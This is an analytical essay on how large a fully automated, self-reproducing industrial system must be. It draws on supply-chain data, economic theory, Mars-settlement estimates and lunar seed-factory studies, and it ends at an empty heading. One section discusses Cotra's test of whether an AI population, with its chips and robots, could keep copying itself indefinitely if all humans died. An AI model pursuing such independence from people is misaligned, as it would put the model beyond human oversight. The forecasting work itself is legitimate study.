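# The scale that fully automated manufacturing needs, and how far production is from it

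## What full automation means, and the terms used to measure scale

Full automation of manufacturing means production that needs no human labour, physical or mental, anywhere in its supply chain. This includes the mines, power stations and toolmakers that supply a factory, and the repair and eventual replacement of every machine. Nobody has built such a system. Some factories run through a night or a weekend with no staff inside, but people still dig the ore, maintain the power lines and help to build the machine tools. Designers of space colonies and self-reproducing machines have long asked how large a production system would have to be before machines could run and renew all of it, and how fast it could then replace production run by people. Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) now ask this too, since AI that could do the mental work of industry would leave the physical system as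 the main limit.

### An electric motor, followed back to the ore

FANUC, a Japanese maker of robots and factory controls, builds servo motors (motors that turn to an exact commanded position) largely with its own robots. Machines do much of the parts fetching, assembly, testing and packing, according to FANUC's *Introduction of Factories*. The shafts and flanges come from a separate plant, where FANUC's *Servo Motor Parts Machining Factory* describes an automatic process that covers metal supply, machining, cleaning, inspection and shipping. Changing the jaws that grip the part in a lathe no longer requires a person either. But when FANUC moved this work into a new building in 2024, it improved the ventilation and put the machines that throw off cutting-fluid mist under the exhaust, to make the air safe for the people who still work there.

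Human work is easier to see one step further back, in the making of the machines that make the parts. The parts plant relies on rows of Robodrills, small machining centres that FANUC also makes. In the Robodrill factory, workers assemble spindles beside collaborative robots. Workers also help to fit the heavy parts of the moulding machines that produce the motors' plastic pieces. E-Mobility Engineering's *Motor development and manufacturing* explains that motor makers in general need machines to wind copper wire onto cores, to bend and insert thicker conductors, and to stamp and stack thin steel sheets. Each of those machines comes from a toolmaker with its own staff and suppliers. Bearings come from another set of plants, which grind hardened steel on machines that also use bearings.

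*U.S. Industrial and Commercial Motor System Market Assessment Report Volume 2* (Newkirk, Rao and Sheaffer, 2021) describes copper wire and electrical steel as the two bottlenecks in motor supply. Electrical steel is a silicon steel that loses little energy in a changing magnetic field, and relatively few companies make it. Recycling provided about 38 per cent of US copper in 2020, and most new copper comes from mines. The strongest magnets need neodymium and often dysprosium, two rare-earth metals. Their ore often contains radioactive thorium, and refiners separate the metals with solvents that can contaminate groundwater. As of the 2021 report, ore from California's Mountain Pass mine still went to China for processing. All of these steps use electricity, so they depend on whoever maintains the power stations and power lines.

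A count of labour hours can miss most of the labour behind a product. In *The transition to electrified vehicles*, Cotterman, Fuchs and Whitefoot (2022) estimated from public data that an electric car's motor and inverter (the device that feeds the motor alternating current) take two to four worker-hours to make. Their figures from factory floors were lower. But they looked mainly at carmakers and their direct suppliers, so the count leaves out the hours of miners, steelworkers and toolmakers, which would still be needed if the motor plant had no staff.

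Many of the remaining jobs are also scattered. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a conversation with Ajeya Cotra of the AI evaluation group METR, the journalist Timothy B. Lee lists mining, logging, climbing telephone poles and crawling under buildings to connect cables. He argues that even if a robot could do 99 per cent of such a task, someone would still have to be on site, at a particular mine in Chile for example, to do the last 1 per cent. In *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, uses US data to model an economy that makes only what it needs to reproduce itself. About a third of the tasks in this economy require movement and manual dexterity. By occupation, half of that manual work is in factories, 32 per cent is outdoors and 18 per cent is maintenance and repair.

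Full automation means that the whole supply chain runs without people. FANUC's plants are evidence that a factory can run for some time with nobody inside. Saying that the motor industry is automated is a much stronger claim, because every plant that makes motors, including old ones and those producing odd sizes in small batches, would have to run without people. Even then, the industry might buy its magnets and presses from firms that rely on workers. Duration matters too, since a plant that runs alone on Saturday may need a fitter on Monday. Binder therefore treats the routine running of a plant as one problem, and installing, maintaining and repairing its equipment as a separate and harder one.

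### Cotra's definition and her three thresholds

Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, proposes a test for whether the whole chain is automated. The test applies to a population of AI systems, together with the chips they run on, the industry that makes and powers those chips, and the robots that build and maintain that industry. The population is self-sufficient if the AIs "could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely" after every human suddenly died. Cotra thinks a self-sufficient population is more likely than not by 2036.

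In the full post in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she divides the test into two parts. To avoid powering down, the AIs would have to repair and eventually replace the power stations, buildings and machines that sustain them. To multiply, they might at first run more copies on existing chips by making their code more efficient. Once those gains ran out, they would need more hardware: robots to mine high-purity quartz, plants to turn it into silicon wafers, lithography machines to pattern the wafers into chips, new buildings to house the chips, and new power sources to run them.

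An AI population would not yet be self-sufficient if AI could run a power station but people still did the work. Cotra considers it an advantage that the definition depends on actual deployment. She also expects an ambiguous period in which a few people still do some tasks and nobody knows how replaceable they are. In the conversation with Lee, she suggests weaker milestones for this period, such as how many people a given AI population needs, and whether they must be experts or could be unskilled workers whom the AI directs through earpieces.

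The same idea applies to production in general. A self-sufficient system could maintain and enlarge itself indefinitely if all human work stopped. It would not have to make everything a modern economy makes. Cotra's AI population, for example, would have no use for clothes or restaurants. A large part of the dispute over size is about how much else it could do without.

Industry can approach that point by degrees, and Cotra named three thresholds in a later post in Planned Obsolescence. They are based on a thought experiment about how much output a sector would lose if all its people were removed. Today every major sector would lose 100 per cent. Farming would lose well over 90 per cent of its yields without machinery, she guesses, but all of them without people, because the harvesters would sit idle. A sector reaches *adequacy* when the loss first drops below 100 per cent. Farming would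 reach it when its machines, left alone, brought in any harvest at all.

A sector reaches *parity* when it would lose more output by giving up its AI than by giving up its people. Suppose, with invented figures, that the world's motor plants make 100 million motors a year, and would make 30 million without AI and 40 million without people. Giving up AI would lose them 70 million motors and giving up people 60 million, so they have passed parity, though people may still be better at many of the jobs. The two losses add up to more than the total because people and machines depend on each other. A sector reaches *supremacy* when removing people raises output. Chess has already reached it, since a human partner only makes the computer play worse. The motor plants would reach it if output rose to 105 million once they no longer had to slow down for the staff.

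Even if every link in the chain worked adequately, that would not be enough to make the chain self-sufficient. If it could produce only 1 per cent of its former output, its machines would probably wear out faster than it could replace them, and output would fall further.

### What makes a plant large

How big a self-sufficient system must be depends partly on how small each of its plants can be. Some of a plant's costs are fixed, meaning that they stay the same however little it makes. The economist Joe Bain, in *Economies of Scale*, attributed the savings of large plants mainly to indivisible equipment, meaning specialised machines, such as stamping presses, that come only in certain sizes. He argued that large plants would have no advantage over small ones if every input could be scaled down without limit. A companion entry under the same title gives the example of a printer who spends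 $55 on set-up, which adds 11 cents to the cost of each copy in a run of 500 but only about half a cent in a run of 10,000.

The table applies this to a hypothetical motor plant. One production line costs $40 million to build and $10 million a year to own and maintain, and it can make at most 100,000 motors a year. Materials and power add $100 per motor.

| Motors per year | Lines needed | Line cost per motor | Total cost per motor |
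|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | $10,000 | $10,100 |
| 10,000 | 1 | $1,000 | $1,100 |
| 50,000 | 1 | $200 | $300 |
| 100,000 | 1 | $100 | $200 |
| 200,000 | 2 | $100 | $200 |

To make more than 100,000 motors, the plant has to add a second line like the first, so the cost per motor stops falling. That volume is its *minimum efficient scale*, the smallest output at which cost per unit is close to its lowest. Bain called it the minimum optimal scale. The figure is invented but plausible, since Cotterman and colleagues ran their model at 100,000 units a year because economies of scale in each component are small at that volume.

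The *smallest workable plant* is the smallest plant that can make the product at all, whatever the cost per unit. For a simple motor, it might be a bench with a hand-fed winder, which would make a thousand motors a year for far less than a nearly idle automatic line. The difference between making a product at all and making it cheaply matters for a system cut off from trade, because such a system cannot do without motors but can tolerate very expensive ones if it needs only a few.

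Geometry also makes larger equipment cheaper per unit of capacity. Doubling the width, height and length of a tank multiplies its surface area by four and its volume by eight. If cost is proportional to surface area and output to volume, cost rises only as the two-thirds power of capacity. Engineers often use a power of about 0.6, so twice the capacity costs about 1.5 times as much. The industrial economist Bela Gold (1983), in *Changing Determinants of Optimal Scale in Production*, accepted this "six-tenths rule" for hollow shells such as tanks, boilers and pipes, but objected to its use for complex machinery, where larger units often need more intricate parts and controls.

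*Capital intensity* is the value of plant and equipment needed per dollar of yearly output. At full volume, the invented line uses $40 million of equipment to make 100,000 motors a year worth $200 each, or $20 million in total, so its capital intensity is 2. At half volume it is 4. The ratio also limits how fast a whole system can grow. If $2 of plant yields $1 a year after the cost of materials and wear, a system that reinvests everything can enlarge its plant by at most 50 per cent a year.

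An industry today can be capital-intensive without equipment being its main cost. Gold put depreciation and interest at about 10 per cent of total cost in steelmaking, so halving the investment per ton would have cut the cost of steel by only 5 per cent. Full automation would eliminate wages, and equipment, including robots, would then make up a larger share of the remaining cost.

### Breadth, volume and closure

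Gold also complained that "scale" is a fuzzy concept. In economic theory, a larger scale meant an enlarged copy of the same plant. Engineers meant a bigger plant with roughly similar products, and statistical studies often just compared groups of plants by employment or output. For a whole production system, scale can also mean either *breadth*, which is how many kinds of thing the system makes, or *volume*, which is how much it makes of each. A country that makes a billion identical bricks has high volume but little breadth, while a research workshop that can build any of ten thousand instruments, one at a time, has great breadth but low volume.

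Carl Feynman wrote in the LessWrong essay *It’s time for a self-reproducing machine* that the smallest technological system able to reproduce itself physically is the entire economy, unless it can take inputs from outside. A commenter replied that the same economy without pianos, piano makers or piano teachers would be slightly simpler and could still reproduce itself. Removing pianos reduces the economy's breadth, but the volume of steel or motors it produces can stay the same.

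Breadth still sets a minimum total size. A system needs at least one workable way to make each thing it depends on, and equipment comes in whole units. If the system uses five kilograms of a chemical a year and the smallest workable plant makes fifty tonnes a year, it must still build that plant. The minimum is lower where one machine can make many things, as a lathe can, or where a product can be redesigned to do without the chemical.

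*Closure* is the share of its parts, materials and energy that a system makes for itself. The figure depends heavily on whether it is measured by mass or by value. In the permanent-magnet motors of most electric cars, magnets account for 30 to 45 per cent of raw-material cost, according to SMM's *Analysis of NEV Motor Raw Material Cost Structure* (2025), though they are a small part of the weight. A system that produced every material in such a motor except the magnets would have a closure of only 55 to 70 per cent by value, but a much higher one by mass. It would still not be self-sufficient, because it could build no more of these motors once its stock of magnets ran out.

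### Three positions on the size required

One view is that a self-sufficient system must be at least as large as the economy of a large country, because modern products draw on too many specialities for anything smaller. The novelist Charlie Stross estimated that maintaining today's technology takes between 100 million and about one billion people, a range that appears in Marginal Revolution's *How many people are needed to maintain current living standards?* (2010). In a 1999 essay excerpted on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson similarly expected future factories and colonies to depend on everyone else far more than people who dream of autonomy expect.

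Others hold that a small industrial core would be enough if its designers drop most products and simplify the rest. Holden Karnofsky suggested in Cold Takes' *Weak point in most important century* that extreme automation of a few activities might be enough for explosive growth, and named computers, solar panels, mining and manufacturing robots, and space probes.

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) takes a third view, that size hardly limits how fast output can grow once machines can do the labour. Growth then depends on how quickly physical capital can reproduce itself, and he estimates that output would double roughly every year. He starts from data on the whole of US industry, so he could accept Stross's estimate of the size required and still expect very fast growth.

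## The case that it takes an economy the size of a large country

People who think a self-sufficient system must be as large as a big country start from an ordinary product and trace its inputs. An electric motor needs steel, copper wire and electricity, and so does nearly everything else that industry makes. Steel in turn needs mines, furnaces, furnace linings and rolling mills, each with its own specialists and special machines. Those specialists are worth having only if enough customers want their work. Ores and fuels also lie far apart, so the system has to cover a large territory and run ships, railways and pipelines. A small system would have to give up some of its specialists or products, or keep buying from outside.

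### Specialists and the size of the market

In 1776, Adam Smith explained that the number of customers limits how far workers can specialise, in the chapter of *The Wealth of Nations* that Econlib hosts as *The Division of Labour is Limited by the Extent of the Market*. A nailer who makes 1,000 nails a day produces 300,000 in a year of 300 working days. Smith thought that such a man in the remote Scottish Highlands could not sell even one day's output in a year. So nobody there lived by making nails, and the country smith did every kind of ironwork. This lowered both the output and the quality of nails. In earlier lectures, quoted in the notes to the Econlib edition, he reckoned that a smith unused to nail-making would struggle to make 300 or 400 bad nails a day, while a practised boy could easily make 2,000 good ones.

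The economist Allyn Young shifted the argument from crafts to equipment in *Increasing Returns and Economic Progress* (1928). He argued that the main benefit of dividing up a complex process is that it becomes a series of simple steps, some of which machines can do. But the machines are worthwhile only at high volume. It would be wasteful to make a hammer to drive a single nail, or to fill a factory with special presses and conveyors to build a hundred cars. The number of nails to be driven also determines whether it is worth building special machinery to make hammers. As markets grow, industries split into more specialized ones. Young gives the example of the early printers, whose successors include the makers of wood pulp, paper, ink ingredients, type metal and printing machines.

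Young measured the size of a market by its buying power, which depends on how much it produces, rather than by area or population alone. By this definition, an automated economy with no human consumers could still have a large market if its mines, steelworks and robot plants bought enough from one another.

George Stigler used the idea to explain which work firms do themselves in *The Division of Labor is Limited by the Extent of the Market* (1951). He treated a firm as a bundle of functions, each with its own cost curve. Some functions get cheaper with volume, but one firm may need too little of them to support a specialist, so it does the work itself at a high cost. Once the industry has grown, its firms together need enough to support a specialist, and they hand the work over. Cotton mills, for example, first built their machinery in their own workshops, which later grew into a separate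 machinery industry. Stigler warned that small economies copying American factories would lack the "vast network of auxiliary industries" that surrounded them. They could follow this year's methods but would struggle to change them the next year.

Stigler's limited statistics fit the theory, though he did not consider them conclusive. The share of US manufacturing companies with plants making successive products fell from 13 per cent in 1919 to 10 per cent in 1937. Half a century later, *Market size and vertical integration* (Elberfeld, 2002) confirmed the hypothesis in a formal model, for the case where firms compete and can enter markets freely.

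These arguments are about minimum efficient scale. They explain why a small economy is poor and inflexible, but not why it would be unable to sustain itself at all. Smith's Highlander could still get nails. A small system fails to sustain itself only if its losses from inefficiency are too large for it to replace its own machines. Suppose, with invented figures, that a set of machines working at full scale can build ten copies of itself before it wears out. If a small system needs five times as much machine time for everything, the set builds two copies and the system still grows. If it needs twenty times as much, the set builds only half a copy and the system runs down. The case for a country-sized minimum depends on losses large enough to prevent replacement, and none of Smith, Young or Stigler measured them.

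### A densely connected economy

An exchange on the forum LessWrong applied the argument to automation. The opening essay described the economy as a graph of linked industries and proposed that an automated part of it could grow by itself. One commenter accepted this picture but argued that the graph is too densely connected for a part to be split off, because almost everything is within three steps of steel, concrete, copper wire and many other staples. A detached sub-economy in the Australian outback would therefore have to make nearly all of these staples at prices comparable to those outside. The commenter concluded that it would have to be at least as big as a large country's economy.

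The requirement about prices is the weak point. If the outback system still trades, it can import the staples it makes badly. If it is cut off, it has no outside price to match and only has to produce enough to replace and enlarge itself.

The claim about density has better support. Economists can check it with an input–output table, which records what each industry in a country buys from every other. In *Measuring the Input Rank in Global Supply Networks*, Rungi, Fattorini and Huremovic (2020) used the US table for 2002, which has 425 industries. They counted 51,768 links between industries, 28.6 per cent of the possible total, and the average path from one industry to another was only 1.7 links long. Supply chains also loop back on themselves. The carmaker Audi has 1,535 direct suppliers in 45 countries, and one of them, Garrett Motion, also supplies two of the others, Brembo and Bosch.

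Input–output networks look so dense partly because statisticians group industries coarsely (*Identifying Key Sectors in the Regional Economy*, 2020). Data on individual firms show a much sparser network. In *Italian Business-to-Business Invoicing Data*, Astuti and Piras (2026) mapped the electronic invoices that Italian companies sent one another in 2019. Their network has 1.64 million firms and 59 million links, just 0.0022 per cent of the possible number. Yet the average distance between two firms is under four steps, because a few firms with very many partners connect the rest. An economy can therefore be sparsely connected and still be hard to divide into separate parts.

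Neither dataset shows how many different things a stripped-down system would have to make. Many of the Italian firms do the same work, so there are fewer kinds of plant than firms. The links also include purchases that a producer could do without, so a steelworks that buys office furniture is linked to the furniture trade. Rungi and colleagues found that services such as research and wholesaling form the core of the US network, while computer and car manufacturing are at its edge because they mostly serve final consumers. In a system run by AI, the computers it needs anyway would do the research, which would hardly count as a separate industry.

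### Work that lies far apart

Cotra asked Timothy B. Lee whether a thousand unskilled people, directed by the AI, could sustain an AI population. Lee thought it would take tens of millions, because the tasks are scattered and someone must be on site wherever robots leave even 1 per cent of a task undone. When Cotra pressed him, he said he did not know whether the total was in the millions, tens of millions or hundreds of millions.

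Cotra replied that the number of bodies needed is a separate question from the number of people. She agreed that an AI civilisation of reasonable size would need millions of bodies, but thought that all except a few thousand might be robots. Her guess that today's AI population needs tens of millions of people to sustain it is close to Lee's. Neither of them had an actual count, and Cotra said she would like someone to map the whole chain and track how the number of people needed shrinks.

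Lee's figure of tens of millions of people is plausible if robots fail at a large share of outdoor work, but it seems high if people are needed only for the last 1 per cent. A site that must have one person on hand at all times needs 168 hours of cover a week, or about four people working 40 hours each, so ten million people could cover about 2.4 million such sites. Mines and power stations alone probably do not number that many, so the figure would have to include many smaller jobs, such as work on telephone poles and cables. Most of those jobs can wait a day or two, and one travelling crew can serve many places.

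### How many people present technology needs

In 2010, Charles Stross gave the best-known estimate of the population needed to sustain modern technology, between 100 million and one billion people. His upper bound is roughly the population of North America, the European Union, Japan, Taiwan and China's industrial zones, which together made up most of the industrial economy at the time. To support the lower bound, he suggested that civil aviation alone might need half a million people across its specialities. He added that a niche with only 500 experts has to train about 20 new ones a year, which requires teachers and extra trainees to allow for dropouts.

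A longer extract in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* adds that familiar products have become much harder to make and repair. The crew of an early nineteenth-century sailing ship could maintain it with the tools and skills on board, but no airline crew could maintain an airliner that way. Designing and building a space suit takes hundreds of people, if not thousands. Stross concluded that colonising Mars might work with a hundred million initial settlers.

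His examples do not add up to 100 million. Reaching that figure would take 200 sectors the size of civil aviation, and he did not list that many. The upper bound also describes who was taking part in the industrial economy, and some of those people were surely not needed. In its reply, Marginal Revolution guessed that a world of one billion people, mostly from the richer countries, would be about 15 per cent poorer than today's, partly because it would lack poor countries that supply raw materials.

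The economist John Quiggin, blogging as John Q (2025), argued from history in *A billion people would be plenty to sustain civilisation*. In the second half of the twentieth century, the rich countries of the OECD made nearly everything a modern economy needs, apart from some raw materials, and their combined population did not reach one billion until 1980. He also estimated that the United States and its suppliers total 600 million people, counting a US population that he put at 400 million, 100 million people abroad who produce its imports, and another 100 million who supply those producers.

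Quiggin was answering fears about falling birth rates, so he needed only to show that a billion people are enough. His evidence supports this, because an economy of that size did exist. It doesn't establish a minimum, and for the lower end he only quoted Stross. One reader replied that 500,000 to one million people could manage with enough automation and small-scale production, but gave no calculation.

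Another reason to expect a large minimum comes from anthropology. In *The Tasmania Effect*, Farrell (2010) connected Stross's question to the theory that small, isolated populations gradually lose complex skills because learners copy imperfectly and have few experts to learn from. Farrell could not vouch for the theory and noted that it seemed to rest more on models than on direct evidence.

### The estimate of 110 settlers on Mars

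Jean-Marc Salotti calculated in 2020 that 110 people would be enough to survive on Mars without help from Earth. He compared the working time the settlers would have with the time they would need. He listed the necessary activities, including growing food, making oxygen, smelting iron and raising children, and estimated how many hours a year each would take a person living alone. He then divided each figure by a *sharing factor*, which reflects how much work people save by sharing equipment and specialising.

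The sharing factor is *n*^*a*, where *n* is the number of settlers and *a* is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the activity. Salotti set *a* at 0.7 for oxygen production, which makes the factor about 25 for 100 settlers. Each of them then works one twenty-fifth of the time that a lone settler would, and the group's total work is only four times a lone settler's. For building a habitat he set *a* at 0.3, which makes the factor about 4 for 100 people. The hours needed per person fall as the settlement grows, and at 110 people they fit within the time available, which Salotti put at 31.25 per cent of each settler's life. However, he assumed ten hours a day for sleep, meals and washing and a quarter of the people unproductive, which gives about 44 per cent, so the minimum would be below 110.

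The formula leaves out the main argument for a large minimum. It doesn't account for the smallest workable size of a plant, or for machines that need other machines to build them. It equals 1 for a single settler, which implies that one person could make solar cells if given enough hours. Salotti acknowledged that making solar cells and space suits without modern tools would be hard, but assumed that the settlers would manage.

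He was also asking about bare survival. His settlers may give up any technology they can live without, and he assumed they would do without computers and robots. Stross wanted to know what it takes to keep present technology going. His question is the relevant one for an AI population, at least for chips, because AIs cannot survive without them.

Survival can also depend on stocks that eventually run out. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026) gives the example of a settlement with a usable reserve of 200 tonnes. If the settlement recycles 98 per cent of what it uses, the reserve lasts 6.85 years, and at 99.9 per cent it lasts 137 years. At the higher rate, several generations could live there without the settlement ever being self-sufficient. The paper also does not call a settlement "self-sustaining" if it relies on long-lived imported precision parts that it cannot yet renew.

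### From people to machines

All these population figures include people whom an automated system would not need. Stross counted trainees and teachers as well as working experts, and a population also has children and pensioners. In Salotti's settlement of 110, people spend half their working time on social activities such as child care, health care and culture. Suppose, for illustration, that half of Stross's 100 million people have jobs, and that half of those jobs provide food, housing, schooling and other things that only people use. That leaves 25 million jobs, which about 6 million robots could do if they worked at human speed for four times as many hours a week.

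The ability to copy skills would also change the argument about specialists. Smith's nailer needs customers all year because he has spent years learning one trade. If a general-purpose robot's software included both skills, it could make nails on Monday and barrels on Tuesday, and be as good at both as a full-time specialist. Rare expertise would no longer need a pool of 500 people, and it would not fade in a small population, as it does in the Tasmania effect. This assumes that AI has already acquired the know-how, which is a separate difficulty.

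Young's version of the argument, which is about equipment, holds up much better. In the example above, about 6 million robots take over the 25 million remaining jobs, but the system still needs its rolling mills, refineries and chip plants, and automating a steel mill does not make it smaller. Young imagined an industrial dictator who tried to achieve fifty years of progress in a few. Two obstacles would stop him: people would have to learn new trades and move house, and capital would take time to build up. Machines that copy skills would remove most of the first obstacle but not the second.

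Flexible robots might reduce the volume a plant needs to produce. *Capability Thresholds and Manufacturing Topology* (2026) defines a minimum economic batch, the smallest production run that pays for itself. It equals the sum of building, equipment, changeover and labour costs, divided by the margin per unit. Robots lower changeover costs if they can switch tasks without retooling, and labour costs if they need no supervisors. The paper argues that local production becomes cheaper than one central factory once the minimum batch is smaller than a single city's demand.

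How much this reduces the minimum batch depends on the other two costs, building and equipment. Suppose these cost $10 million, changeovers and labour cost $30 million, and each unit earns a $100 margin. The minimum batch is then 400,000 units, and removing the changeover and labour costs reduces it to 100,000. But if building and equipment cost $10 billion, the same saving reduces the batch by only about 0.3 per cent. Robots would therefore help most in assembly and machining, and least in the plants that already need the largest markets.

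Distance would also still matter. Smith wrote that moving 200 tons of goods between London and Edinburgh took 50 waggons, 100 men and 400 horses by road, but only one ship with six or eight men by sea. Automation would remove the men, but not the need to supply and replace the waggons, horses or ship. Clustering can partly make up for a small system's size, as it did in Birmingham around 1860, where Stigler describes thousands of gunmakers passing parts between neighbouring workshops. But mines cannot move closer together, and even the OECD countries bought some of their raw materials from elsewhere.

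Smith also noted that goods with a high price for their weight can cover the cost of a long journey. Distance is therefore less of an obstacle than a map of the world's mines would suggest. Heavy materials such as iron ore, limestone and sand are found in many places, and a small system would need little of the rare earths, which come from few places. Such a system might need a few very long supply lines, but it would not have to occupy the territory they cross.

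## The case that a small industrial core could supply itself

Most of what factories make goes to consumers, and only a small part is machinery to replace or expand production. People who think a self-sufficient system could be small start from this difference. A group of mines, metalworks, machine shops and motor plants that sold only to one another would not need the plants that make cars, clothes or refrigerators. If it could also buy a few items that are difficult to make, especially computer chips, from outside, it might keep growing whatever happened in the rest of the economy.

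A January 2026 essay, which opened the LessWrong exchange on linked industries, argues that an automated industrial core could grow without the rest of the economy growing in proportion. It responds to forecasters who say that automating a share *x* of the economy can multiply output by at most 1/(1−*x*), a limit that assumes all sectors must expand together. Tenfold growth in industry would not require farmers to grow ten times as much corn, or lawyers to bring ten times as many lawsuits, and robots need no schools, doctors or houses. The core's growth would be limited by raw materials, the speed of its own machines, and whatever it still had to trade for, such as semiconductors and rare earths.

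The core would make its own steel, concrete and copper wire, so the objection that industry is too densely connected to split weakens this argument less than it seems to. Nobody in the exchange listed the plants that a separable core would include. The essay's author conceded that it would be very big, but thought it would be far smaller than today's manufacturing and that chip-making could come later.

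### A 100-tonne seed for the Moon

Designers of lunar factories have gone into more detail, because sending each kilogram from Earth is so expensive that they have to consider what a factory can do without. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), which reports on a 1980 NASA summer study, describes a proposed 100-tonne "seed" factory. Robots would strip-mine the lunar soil, and chemical plants would separate it into metals, silicon and other materials. Other machines would cast parts, trim them with lasers and assemble them. A canopy of solar cells over the factory would supply about 1.7 megawatts. In each working year, the seed would make 100 tonnes of its own components, enough for a complete copy.

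The team assumed the one-year copying time and largely chose the mass too. They picked 100 tonnes partly because four Apollo missions could have landed roughly that much and a former head of NASA had used the figure in public. A much smaller factory would also have needed a different design, because the smallest practical acid plant for refining the soil weighs about one tonne, and the seed would have two of 1.25 tonnes each.

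The team's estimates for the components add up to between 63 and 146 tonnes. The equipment for making parts could weigh anything from 137 kilograms to 20 tonnes. The lower total excludes electronics manufacture, which the team put at 3 tonnes. A second design from the same study would have needed tens of gigawatts, thousands of times as much power as the first, though that factory would also have made goods for export. Freitas and Gilbreath state that the minimum size of a self-sufficient machine economy "remains unknown", and their own figures support this.

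The team argued that such an economy is possible. Whenever the factory cannot make one of its parts, the designers add a machine that can. That machine may contain other parts the factory cannot make, which require more machines. The list of parts eventually stops growing if each kind of part requires, on average, less than one new kind. If the first design has 1,000 kinds of part, the list ends at 2,000 kinds when each requires an average of half a new kind, and at 10,000 when each requires 0.9. At an average of one or more, the list never ends. Today's economy shows that a finite list exists, since its machines, with human help, make all its machines, but it does not show that the list can be short.

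Simplification helps most clearly in the choice of materials. Freitas and Zachary (1981) calculated how much lunar soil a factory would have to process to obtain every chemical element it uses. A factory using the 84 elements of US industry would need 2,984 kilograms of soil for each kilogram of product. The lunar factory, designed around 18 elements, would need only 45. Either factory could get more than 90 per cent of its materials, by mass, from 14 kilograms of soil or less, so most of the digging would be for the rest. The calculation covers only the supply of elements, not whether the factory could turn them into products such as silicon chips.

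### Starting with crude machines

*Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2016) proposes starting with equipment that cannot copy itself. The first load, about 7.7 tonnes, would contain excavators, chemical plants, a metal refinery, eight 3D printers and three humanoid robots that people on Earth would operate remotely. The refinery could make only poor alloys at first, so the second generation of machines would be 2.5 times as heavy as the first to do the same work. Each later generation would make better materials and more of its own parts. Metzger and colleagues compare this to starting with the machines of the 1700s and catching up with the present in a few decades.

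Electronics would come last. The third generation would make 90 per cent of its electronics on the Moon but still import the chips. The fourth would build lithography machines in dust-free laboratories, the fifth would make chips with them, and the sixth would import nothing. In the group's spreadsheet model, landing a total of 12 tonnes leads to 156 tonnes of equipment and 60 robots by the end. Landing 41 tonnes and manufacturing at full speed leads to up to 40,000 tonnes of equipment and 100,000 robots.

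Metzger and colleagues also ran the model without local chip-making. In that run, the mass of imported chips grows exponentially along with the industry, and within a few decades the chips alone cost too much to launch. The group therefore treats high closure as a temporary stage that the industry has to get through before it becomes large.

The model balances mass, energy and production time but has no list of parts, so it shows that the machines could make enough mass but only assumes that they could make the parts needed. The plan depends on robots one day building lithography machines on the Moon as easily as people build them on Earth, which the group expects to happen. The main scenarios also assume that each printer makes 0.5 kilograms of parts an hour, while commercial printers of the time made 0.10 to 0.15. At that slower speed, a generation of machines might take ten years to build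 the next one instead of two. The group proposes printing moulds and casting most parts in them, which should be much faster.

The equipment on the Moon stays near 100 tonnes for several generations in the slower scenario, and the group takes this as support for the NASA figure. The support is weak because the group chose the masses and the production rate itself.

### A machine shop that copies itself

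Carl Feynman's design is for Earth and is far smaller. It is a 50-kilogram metal box, one metre on each side, full of robot arms and small machine tools, with most of its software in a distant data centre. Someone feeds in about 60 kilograms of steel castings, electronics and other supplies, and some weeks later the box has built a copy of itself. Between copies, it could earn money by making metal parts to order.

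Feynman estimated the copying time by taking the price of the tools in an ordinary machine shop, subtracting the cost of the steel, and treating the rest as machinists' wages. This gave about a year for one machinist to build a second shop, which a professional machinist thought was about right. A robot could work four times as many hours, but Feynman expected it to be clumsy and take twice as long over each job, so the copy would take six months. Making every machine five times smaller would cut that to about five weeks.

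Smaller machines make proportionally smaller parts faster. A part one-fifth as long, wide and high has 1/125 of the volume. A cutter one-fifth the size, moving at the same speed, removes metal at 1/25 of the rate, so the part takes a fifth of the time. If the number of boxes doubled every five weeks, one box would become about a thousand in a year and a billion in three years.

The one-year starting figure may be too low. Feynman's method infers labour from the price of a lathe, which includes marketing and profit, and this pushes the estimate up. But the price also reflects the efficiency of toolmakers who use special equipment at high volume, and a general shop building one lathe at a time would take longer. Feynman allowed for this by including special machines for winding motors, drawing wire and grinding ball bearings, but he acknowledged that he might have missed some.

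Several processes work less well when scaled down to fit the box. Small electric motors are bulkier for the work they do, and small ovens lose heat too quickly. Molten steel also cools too fast in small amounts, so Feynman guessed that a steelworks should melt at least a cubic metre at a time, enough for about 100 boxes. If each box needs a new load every month, a steelworks making five such batches a day could supply 15,000 boxes. Together those boxes would weigh 750 tonnes and, at 3 kilowatts each, use 45 megawatts. The steelworks could serve fewer boxes by standing idle most of the time, but its steel would cost more per tonne. Either way, the minimum size of a system that makes its own steel depends on the furnace, and chip plants are far larger than a steelworks of this size.

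Feynman estimated that steel makes up 92 per cent of the box's inputs by weight, lubricant and cutting fluid another 6 per cent, and everything else, including copper wire, grinding wheels, insulation and electronics, the remaining 2 per cent. He got these shares by scaling down the material use of the whole US economy, not from a parts list. He would shorten the list of inputs by using older designs. For example, the cutting tools would be hardened steel, which the box could soften, recut and harden again, instead of the carbide that modern shops buy. One reader objected that good tool steel also contains uncommon metals, and that shops switched to carbide because it was worth the money. Giving up carbide shortens the parts list but makes the core slower to copy itself.

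### Chains of simple machines

The engineer Eric Drexler argues in *Toward deep automation* that general-purpose robots would be a poor way to mass-produce goods. In his example, a product requires 1,000 separate motions. One robot can do them all in sequence, or the product can move along a line of 1,000 simple devices that each do one. If each device costs a hundredth as much as a robot and moves ten times as fast, the line makes 1,000 times as much for the same money. General-purpose robots would be left with rare jobs, such as assembling the line. AI would matter most as a designer, because each line needs many specialized machines, and designing them is an expensive bottleneck.

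Drexler's arithmetic is sound for mass production, but a small core might not need mass production. If the robot in his example takes one second per motion, it finishes a product about every 17 minutes, or some 31,500 a year. The line costs as much as ten robots and makes ten products a second. A core that needs 1,000 motors a year would use the line for less than two minutes a year, while one robot could make them in 12 days. The line becomes cheaper only above about 315,000 motors a year.

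A core might start with general-purpose robots and add specialized production lines as it grows. It would be slow at first and faster later. The smallest core that can copy itself is probably much smaller than the core that grows fastest.

### The arithmetic of imports

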